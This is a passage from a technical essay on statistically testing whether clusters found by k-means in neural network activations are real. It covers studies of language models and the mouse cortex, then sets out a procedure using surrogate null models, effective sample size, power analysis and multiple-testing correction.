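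Evidence from language models is less direct. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* tests whether models organise problems by topic, such as algebra or geometry, or by solution method. Eight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved the same 3,800 problems from five collections. The researchers ran each solution through the model again and recorded three numbers for each module. Two measure the average size of the module's activations, and the third multiplies this size by a gradient, which reflects how strongly the module's weights affect the prediction of the solution's text. Each point therefore summarises how active each part of the network was, rather than recording the activations of one layer.

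They clustered the solutions separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and collection. For each combination, they scaled the points to unit length, reduced them to 20 dimensions, scaled them again and ran k-means with k from 5 to 12, keeping the k with the highest silhouette score. This gave 225 groups in total, with a mean score of 0.204.

In all eight cells for MATH, a collection of competition problems, the chosen k was 5, the lowest value allowed. The totals for the other collections imply that k was 5 in at least 21 of the 40 cells. A k below 5 might have scored higher, so the result does not show that the models have about five methods for solving competition problems.

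Every one of the 40 partitions scored higher than 200 random partitions with the same group sizes, and the study concludes from this that the clusters are real. But this is a label-shuffling test, and k-means partitions of a single Gaussian also pass it. In the study's own baseline, which clustered the solutions by their words instead of by activations, the partitions passed in all 40 cells too.

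The word-based baseline is more useful for comparing content. In 81.8% of the word-based groups, more than 70% of the solutions came from a single topic. The same was true of 36.9% of the activation-based groups, but over half of these came from GSM8K, which has only one topic. In the two collections of competition problems, only one group in 86 was dominated by a topic. The activation-based groups are therefore not just a copy of the topic labels or of the vocabulary in the solutions.

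### Coherent examples from a continuum

To find out what the solutions in each group had in common, the researchers gave two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the five solutions nearest to each centroid. A group counted as coherent if at least four of the five followed one specific method that did more than restate the topic. Claude judged 82.2% of the groups coherent and GPT-5.4 judged 77.3%. For control sets of five solutions drawn at random from other groups in the same cell, Claude judged 6.2% coherent and GPT-5.4 judged 11.2%.

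In one of the more striking groups, the five central solutions came from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, but all five turned the problem into equations and eliminated variables until one equation could be solved.

A continuum would also produce the difference between 80% and 10%, so the difference doesn't show that clusters exist. Suppose 1,000 reviews are spread evenly along a scale from angry to delighted, and k-means cuts the scale into five groups of 200. The five reviews nearest to a centroid span about 0.4% of the scale, so they sound very similar. Five reviews drawn at random from the other groups typically span more than half of it. A judge would call the first set coherent and the second incoherent, even though no gap separates the groups.

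The control is unfair because the real sets consist of close neighbours and the control sets do not. A fairer control would use the five solutions nearest to an arbitrary point, or to a point on the border between two groups. If the judges found solutions near a border just as coherent as those near a centroid, their verdicts would not be evidence for clusters. The verdicts do support the claim that solutions with similar activation summaries tend to use similar methods.

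### Changing the method by prompting

A separate experiment used prompts to change the solution method directly. Each of 50 problems had one baseline prompt, two paraphrases of it, and several prompts that asked for different valid methods (130 of these in all). The researchers clustered each model's solutions and computed two numbers. The shift rate is the share of problems for which the requested methods landed in at least two different groups. Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases that stayed in the baseline's group. The thresholds, set in advance, were at least 0.50 for the shift rate and 0.70 for invariance, and seven of the eight models met both.

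The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a problem with several method prompts has several chances to shift. Suppose a problem has three method prompts, and each stays in the baseline's group with the same probability p as a paraphrase. If the outcomes are independent, at least one prompt leaves the group with probability 1 − p³. The table compares this probability with the observed shift rates.

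| Model | Paraphrase invariance | Shift if prompts acted like paraphrases | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

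The calculation is rough because the number of prompts varied between problems and two paraphrases of the same problem probably give correlated results. Still, it suggests that asking for a different method had a large effect in Ministral-8B but hardly more effect than rewording in the smallest Qwen model.

The experiment keeps the problem the same while changing the method, so it can rule out differences between problems as the cause of the shifts, which the judges could not do. But changing the method also changes the text, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Running the same solutions through an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the grouping comes from the text alone. The shifts could also occur without gaps between the groups. For example, a prompt that made a review slightly more positive could move it across a cluster boundary on the scale of sentiment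 and change its k-means label.

### Sentences from an agent's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues made a weaker claim about the twelve k-means groups in the maze study. They numbered the groups instead of naming them because the groups only weakly matched the labels for the sentences' functions. The weak match may be partly due to labelling errors. The model gpt-oss-20b assigned the labels, and the researchers compared them with their own on a sample of 152 sentences. The model was right 78% of the time when it labelled a sentence as solving the maze, but only 32% of the time when it labelled one as checking earlier work.

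The numbered groups were still useful. The researchers identified the commitment point in each chain of reasoning, after which the model's preferred move never changed. Group 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at these points, but only 5.9% of control sentences from the same position in reasoning about the same decisions. Matching by position matters because the content of the reasoning changes as it goes on, so a group could be common at the commitment point only because that point tends to come halfway through.

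Four groups, including group 10, were also more common where the preferred move changed, whether the new move was better or worse. Okcu and colleagues therefore link these groups to revising a decision in general rather than to correcting errors. None of these findings depends on gaps between the groups. K-means groups can work like age bands, which can show that an illness is more common after 60 even though age is continuous.

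### Emotions

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) asked seven language models to identify the emotion in 36,308 Reddit comments, each already labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They clustered the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, with k set to 28.

At the best layer of each model, the adjusted mutual information between groups and labels was between 0.171 and 0.213, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The scores could be this low even if the emotions do form clusters, because k-means tends to split large clusters and absorb small ones, even when k equals the number of labels. Neutral comments made up 35% of the data, while only 39 comments were labeled as grief.

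Iyer and colleagues then tried every k from 2 to 35. The silhouette score was highest at k = 2 in all seven models, and the two groups roughly separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%. They interpret this as a coarse structure that organises the activations more strongly than the 28 emotions do. They may be right, but a single stretched cloud whose longest direction runs from negative to positive would give the same result.

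In the 28-group partition, two comments with the same label shared a group 14% to 18% of the time. Comments with different labels from the same family of emotions, such as fear and nervousness, shared a group 5% to 6% of the time, and comments from different families about 3% of the time. The activations therefore reflect how closely emotions are related. Either a smooth space of emotions or small clusters nested inside larger ones would produce this pattern.

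The pattern was significant in every setting with k-means, but in only 10% to 80% of settings, depending on the model, with a method that merges groups by their average distance. The second analysis also used a different distance measure and a smaller sample, so the clustering method alone may not explain the difference.

As in the image classifiers, linear probes recovered more than the clusters did. They predicted the 28 emotions with a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40 out of 1, a score that weights rare and common emotions equally. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain detailed information about emotion, and suggest that it may lie in a continuous or hierarchical space that k-means does not capture well.

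The match with the labels also depended on how they collected the activations. In the smallest Llama model, it fell from 0.171 to 0.106 when the prompt did not ask about emotion, and to 0.045 when they kept the question but averaged the activations over the comment's tokens. The groups may therefore reflect the answer the model is about to give as much as its representation of the comment.

### The inputs of single neurons

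In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used k-means to study why single neurons respond to unrelated things. They picked 50 random neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B and, for each neuron, divided the contexts where it was active into 16 groups. They described each context by the activations of other neurons in the layer and compared contexts by cosine distance.

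A test of the groups gave a language model ten contexts from each of two groups of the same neuron, followed by a new context from one of them. The model chose the correct group 93.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For groups based on transcoders, which are trained to approximate a layer using few active features at a time, accuracy ranged from 79.3% to 93.7%.

An accuracy of 93.3% is also about what one would expect from a continuum. If k-means cuts a line into 16 slices, 15 of the 120 possible pairs of slices are neighbours. A judge who could only guess between neighbouring slices, but was always right about the rest, would be correct 93.75% of the time. Testing only neighbouring groups would be more informative. The test does show that the groups differ in ways a reader can recognise, unlike groups made by dividing the contexts at random.

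For some neurons, separate groups are plausible on other grounds. One neuron responded to "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", among other words. These are distinct tokens, and a UMAP plot of the neuron's strongest activations showed them in separate clumps, but the clumps may be artefacts of UMAP. Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that two learned features that seem to divide the neuron's responses are sometimes active together, so the two features may instead lie on one continuous surface. They also report that some of a neuron's activations fit no particular theme, but k-means assigns those to a group anyway.

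### Categories of neurons in the mouse cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about whether neurons come in distinct functional types. Posani, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*). They analysed recordings of more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex during a complex task. They described each neuron by how it responded to sensory, cognitive and movement variables, and measured how strongly the neurons clustered by these responses. This corresponds to clustering the columns of an activation matrix, not the rows.

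Across the whole cortex, the neurons' responses formed categories that followed the anatomical connections between regions. Within single regions, categories were rare and limited to primary sensory areas, such as the primary visual area. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, which shows clear clusters from afar and a mixture of views up close. Similarly, units pooled from many layers of an artificial network might form groups that match the layers, even if the units within each layer vary continuously.

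Most of the errors described so far, such as shuffling labels or ignoring correlations, make clusters appear where there are none. A poor null model is therefore less likely to explain a finding that categories are rare than a finding that they are common. Low power is a more likely problem, because the recordings contain only about 330 units per region on average, and small or weakly separated groups could have gone undetected.

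Posani and colleagues also found that regions with weaker categories had higher-dimensional activity. In every region, a linear readout could separate nearly all combinations of the experimental conditions, whether or not the neurons there fell into categories.

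## Testing one layer step by step

A researcher can test whether one layer's activations form clusters by combining the methods described so far into one procedure. It relies on surrogate datasets, which are artificial data drawn from a null model.

1. State which sense of "cluster" the claim needs.
2. Sample activations that are independent of one another, ideally one per document.
3. Fix the preprocessing, the clustering method, the number of restarts and the range of k. The range must include k = 1, so that "no clusters" is a possible result.
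4. Fit a null model to the layer, usually a matched Gaussian, and draw the surrogate datasets from it.
5. Run the same analysis on the real data and on every surrogate, including dimension reduction and the search over k.
6. Compute a p-value and an effect size.
7. Test for several density peaks.
8. Correct for the number of layers tested.
9. Plant artificial clusters of known separation in surrogate data and measure how often the procedure detects them.

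The first step determines which result matters. If the claim is that a layer sorts its inputs into kinds with few activations in between, the claim is about density peaks, and step 7 is the main test. If the claim is only that the activations come from several overlapping populations, a single peak doesn't contradict it, but the researcher needs a reason to think each population would be Gaussian on its own.

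### Independent activations

Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, and their activations reflect much of this, so they are not independent samples. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions in the same text. In five language models, the similarity was generally greater in deeper layers. It fell with distance but levelled off above zero, because each text has its own average activation. Sampling tokens far apart in a document therefore removes only part of the dependence.

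A standard formula gives the number of independent points that a dependent sample is worth:

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of points per document and ρ is the correlation between points from the same document. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, where the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one. In the maze study, 25,000 sentences came from 95 runs, or about 263 per run. If ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 920 independent sentences. More sentences from the same runs would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed the number of runs divided by ρ, which is 950 here.

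The right ρ depends on what the researcher measures. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compared drawing whole documents with drawing single sentences from a collection of 946 documents. For the share of sentences below a cutoff on one score, drawing whole documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 at the 80% level but 1.6 at the 95% level. A ρ estimated for the average activation may therefore be wrong for SigClust's cluster index, which is the within-cluster share of variance.

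Some studies of language models avoid the problem by counting larger units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. Counting responses separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold in one of its experiments. *EpiKV* (2026), a study of reducing language models' memory use, counts chains of reasoning instead of tokens. It makes no claims about single layers for AIME, a set of competition problems, where it had 11 chains or fewer.

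Dependence can also create clusters. Suppose documents vary continuously in their average activation, and this variation accounts for a share ρ of the variance in each of D uncorrelated directions. The centres of two random documents are then typically

√(2ρD/(1 − ρ))

standard deviations apart, relative to the spread within a document. With ρ = 0.1 and D = 50, the distance is 3.3, so the tokens of two documents form two density peaks. A test would be right to detect these peaks in the sample, but a new pair of documents would put them somewhere else.

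Taking one activation per document removes most of this dependence. The documents should also be distinct, since near-duplicates reintroduce it. Llewellyn and colleagues estimated that treating every benchmark prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The distribution of activations also depends on position in the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that activations extend in more directions later in a text than near its start. In surrogate data whose statistics did not depend on position, the number of directions stayed nearly constant. A sample of both early and late tokens therefore mixes different distributions, which alone may explain why it departs from a Gaussian. Sampling from a narrow range of positions is safer, as is leaving out the opening tokens, which often have massive activations.

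If there are too few documents to use only one activation from each, a researcher could subtract each document's mean from its activations, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did to remove the part that a whole text shares. But this would also erase any clusters made of whole documents, such as code and prose. Alternatively, the researcher could use a null model that includes the dependence between tokens from the same document. For each real document, this model draws a centre from a Gaussian fitted to the real document means, then draws as many tokens around it as the real document has, using the covariance within documents. Any clumps that come only from having few documents then appear in the surrogates too. This model still leaves out the extra similarity between neighbouring tokens.

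### Surrogates for the whole analysis

*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which concerns brain responses to natural stimuli, explains that the properties a surrogate method preserves define the null hypothesis. No method is best for every question. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for research on networks of neurons, shifts each neuron's recording in time by a different amount, then repeats the complete preprocessing and analysis on the shifted data. Repeating every step is also right when testing a layer. The shifting removes correlations between neurons, which suits a test of whether they act together but would make the null data too round for a test of clusters.

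*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that interpretability researchers test their findings against explicit null models and report uncertainty and scope. Its suggested nulls include random rotations of the activations, shuffled labels and networks with random weights. None of these nulls works in a test for clusters, as the earlier examples of rotated image patches, shuffled labels and an untrained ResNet152 show.

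A matched Gaussian is a better starting point. The surrogates should go through the same preprocessing as the real activations. If the researcher scales activations to unit length and keeps 50 principal components, each surrogate must also be scaled and then reduced to 50 components computed from that surrogate. One can average the p-values for k from 2 to 10, as Hennig and Lin do, and conclude k = 1 if the combined result is not significant. With 999 surrogates, nine values of k and ten restarts, this takes about 90,000 runs of k-means.

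### An example with 50 components

Suppose the researcher keeps 50 principal components, and the variance of the j-th is proportional to 1/j. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50 is 4.499, so the first component holds 1/4.499, or 22.2%, of the variance. If k-means with two groups cuts across this component and removes a share q of its variance, the cluster index is

1 − 0.222q.

For a Gaussian, q is 2/π, which gives an index of 0.859. The table shows how the index changes when the first component has a different shape but the same variance. The other 49 components are Gaussian. The last column is the variance removed from the data divided by the variance removed from a matched Gaussian.

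| First component | Density peaks | Cluster index | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | One | 0.859 | 1.00 |
| Two equal Gaussians, 2 standard deviations apart | One | 0.849 | 1.07 |
| Uniform | None | 0.833 | 1.18 |
| Two equal Gaussians, 3.04 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.833 | 1.18 |
| Two equal Gaussians, 4 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.819 | 1.28 |
| Two equal Gaussians, 6 standard deviations apart | Two | 0.800 | 1.41 |
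| Only two values | Two | 0.778 | 1.57 |

The index is only 0.081 lower when the first component takes just two values than when the data are a single Gaussian. A flat continuum produces almost a third of that drop. An index of 0.833 could come from that continuum or from two blurred clusters, and collecting more data would make the estimate more precise without distinguishing between them.

For a Gaussian with these variances, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.176/√n. With 1,000 independent activations, this is 0.0056, so an index of 0.833 is 4.5 standard deviations below the Gaussian value. The researcher can reject the Gaussian with confidence, but this result doesn't establish whether there are clusters.

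A test for several peaks along the first component, such as the dip test, can distinguish the two cases because only the blurred clusters have a valley between them. The dip test needs roughly 1,000 activations to detect a valley this shallow. With 300, you would probably reject a Gaussian but get a non-significant dip in either case.

Repeating steps 4 to 6 with Helgeson and Bair's single-peaked null model gives a second check. This model smooths the principal components. If the first component is uniform, smoothing leaves it almost unchanged, so the surrogates also score about 0.833 and the real value is not unusual. If the first component is a mixture of two equal Gaussians, smoothing widens them until their means are exactly 2 standard deviations apart, and the surrogates score 0.849. With 1,000 activations, the real value of 0.833 is about 2.8 standard deviations below that.

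Dependence between activations can change these conclusions. An index of 0.850 from 25,000 independent activations would be 7.6 standard deviations below the Gaussian value. If the 25,000 activations carried only as much information as 920 independent ones, the same index would be 1.5 standard deviations below, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The index can miss clusters that are separated along a component other than the first. In this example, the second component holds 11.1% of the variance. Even if it took only two values, separating them would remove 11.1%, while cutting the Gaussian first component removes 14.1%. K-means would cut the first component, and the index would stay at 0.859 despite two perfectly separated clusters. The researcher should therefore also test the other leading components for more than one peak, and correct for the number of components tested.

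### Planting clusters to measure power

A non-significant result is little evidence against clusters unless the procedure would have detected clusters of the size that matters. To measure its power, one can plant clusters in surrogate datasets and calculate the share that give a significant result. For two equal clusters Δ within-cluster standard deviations apart along a component with variance 1, one can multiply the values by s = 1/√(1 + Δ²/4), then add sΔ/2 to half of them and subtract it from the rest. With Δ = 3, the values are multiplied by 0.555 and shifted by 0.832 in each direction. The variance stays at 1, so the clusters can't be detected from the covariance.

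The table gives the cluster index's approximate power in the 50-component example, assuming a 5% significance level and independent activations. The values come from a large-sample formula, but a real study should use simulation instead.

| Planted clusters | 250 activations | 1,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 2 standard deviations apart, first component | 22% | 54% |
| 3 standard deviations apart, first component | 73% | Over 99% |
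| 4 standard deviations apart, first component | 99% | Over 99% |
| Any distance apart, second component | About 5% | About 5% |

Planting clusters with no separation checks the false-positive rate. Lin and Fukuyama did this for their test by narrowing the gap between two box-shaped groups of 50 points to zero. With no gap, the test gave no false positives in 100 datasets at 5, 10 or 20 dimensions, and one per 100 datasets at 50 and at 100 dimensions. These rates are well below 5%, so the test is conservative and probably loses some power.

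Published sample-size advice may not apply to a test with surrogates. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* found that 20 points per group were enough when the groups lay 4 standard deviations apart, and that adding more hardly helped. But that study counted clusters as detected when the silhouette score reached 0.5. In a large sample the score settles at a fixed value, so more data cannot change whether it passes the threshold. A comparison with surrogates, however, gains power as the sample grows. Some planted clusters should also be unequal in size, such as 90% and 10% of the points, because the index is much worse at detecting those.

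### Testing several layers

If none of 32 layers has clusters and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%, assuming the tests are independent. The *Dead Salmons* paper shows this effect in a language model with random weights. The paper compared the principal components of every layer with the sentiment of 300 film reviews and found several "significant" correlations without correcting for multiple tests.

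The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At the 5% level, the threshold for 32 layers is 0.0016. The smallest p-value that m surrogates can give is 1/(m + 1), so 20 surrogates are enough for a single test, but testing 32 layers requires about 640 for each layer. *Statistical Testing on Directed Graphs by Surrogate Data Generation* (2026) gives the general number of surrogates needed per test as the number of tests divided by the significance level.

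The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/32, and reports every layer up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false positives among the layers reported. Pérez-Reche applied it to different values of k instead of layers. On 100 two-dimensional uniform datasets, his test flagged at least one value of k in 22 datasets without the correction and in 3 with it.

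Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so clusters in ten consecutive layers are closer to one finding than to ten. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) raises the same issue for attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Because heads in one layer share inputs, treating them as independent inflates significance. For layers, one could draw each surrogate from one Gaussian fitted to all layers together, record its most extreme z-score across layers, and compare the real layers' z-scores with these extremes. This accounts for the similarity between layers but needs enough activations to estimate the joint covariance.

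### Reading the results

| Single Gaussian | Several peaks | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Found | Separate clusters, or a curved continuum flattened onto a line | Look for a dense path around the gap |
| Rejected | Not found | A flat, skewed or curved continuum, or overlapping components | Try a single-peaked null and check the power of the peak test |
| Not rejected | Found | Small clusters, or clusters along a direction that k-means did not cut | Examine the points on each side of the gap |
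| Not rejected | Not found | No evidence of clusters | Report which planted clusters the tests would have detected |

The result in the first row is the best evidence for clusters, but a ring also produces it. A density-peak method like Doimo's can help distinguish clusters from a ring because it can follow a curved continuum.

Even a convincing gap does not validate a particular k-means partition. If a layer has two clusters and the researcher asked for twelve groups, at least ten of the boundaries are arbitrary. To justify all twelve groups, the researcher would have to show, on activations not used to form them, that the density drops between each pair of neighbouring groups.

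In the third row, the k-means groups are probably not the clusters that the peak test found. The gap may separate a few unusual tokens from the rest, or lie along the second component as in the example. Reading the inputs on both sides of the gap helps in judging whether the division is interesting.

The conclusion in the last row should cover only clusters that the test had enough power to detect. With 250 activations in the example, a researcher could be fairly confident that there are no two equal clusters 4 standard deviations apart along the first component, but clusters 2 standard deviations apart would remain quite possible. An index well above the surrogates' values can also mean that the test is missing clusters. If the first component had a sharp peak and exponential tails, the expected index would be 0.889, and real clusters along another component could easily go undetected. In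 that case, the null model should have heavy tails too.

### When no test is needed

Many uses of k-means do not depend on whether clusters exist. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) uses it to assign each token in a vocabulary to one of a few coarse codes (16 by default), and fixes the assignment before training a text-generating model. The silhouette scores were between 0.003 and 0.075. The codes are useful if the model works better with them than with other codes of the same size, and neither these scores nor a test for clusters would determine that.

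The same applies when groups serve as an index, as they did in the maze study by Okcu and colleagues. Such an analysis needs a fair control and groups that stay the same throughout. Hennig and Lin likewise note that grouping methadone patients can make dosage patterns easier to discuss, even if the patients don't fall into real clusters.

Exploratory work is another exception. The *Dead Salmons* paper exempts studies that generate hypotheses, and reading examples from each k-means group is a reasonable way to come up with hypotheses. A researcher needs to test for clusters once they make a claim about the layer itself, such as "the layer represents twelve kinds of reasoning step". They don't need evidence of gaps between groups to say that "group 10 is more common where the model commits to a move".
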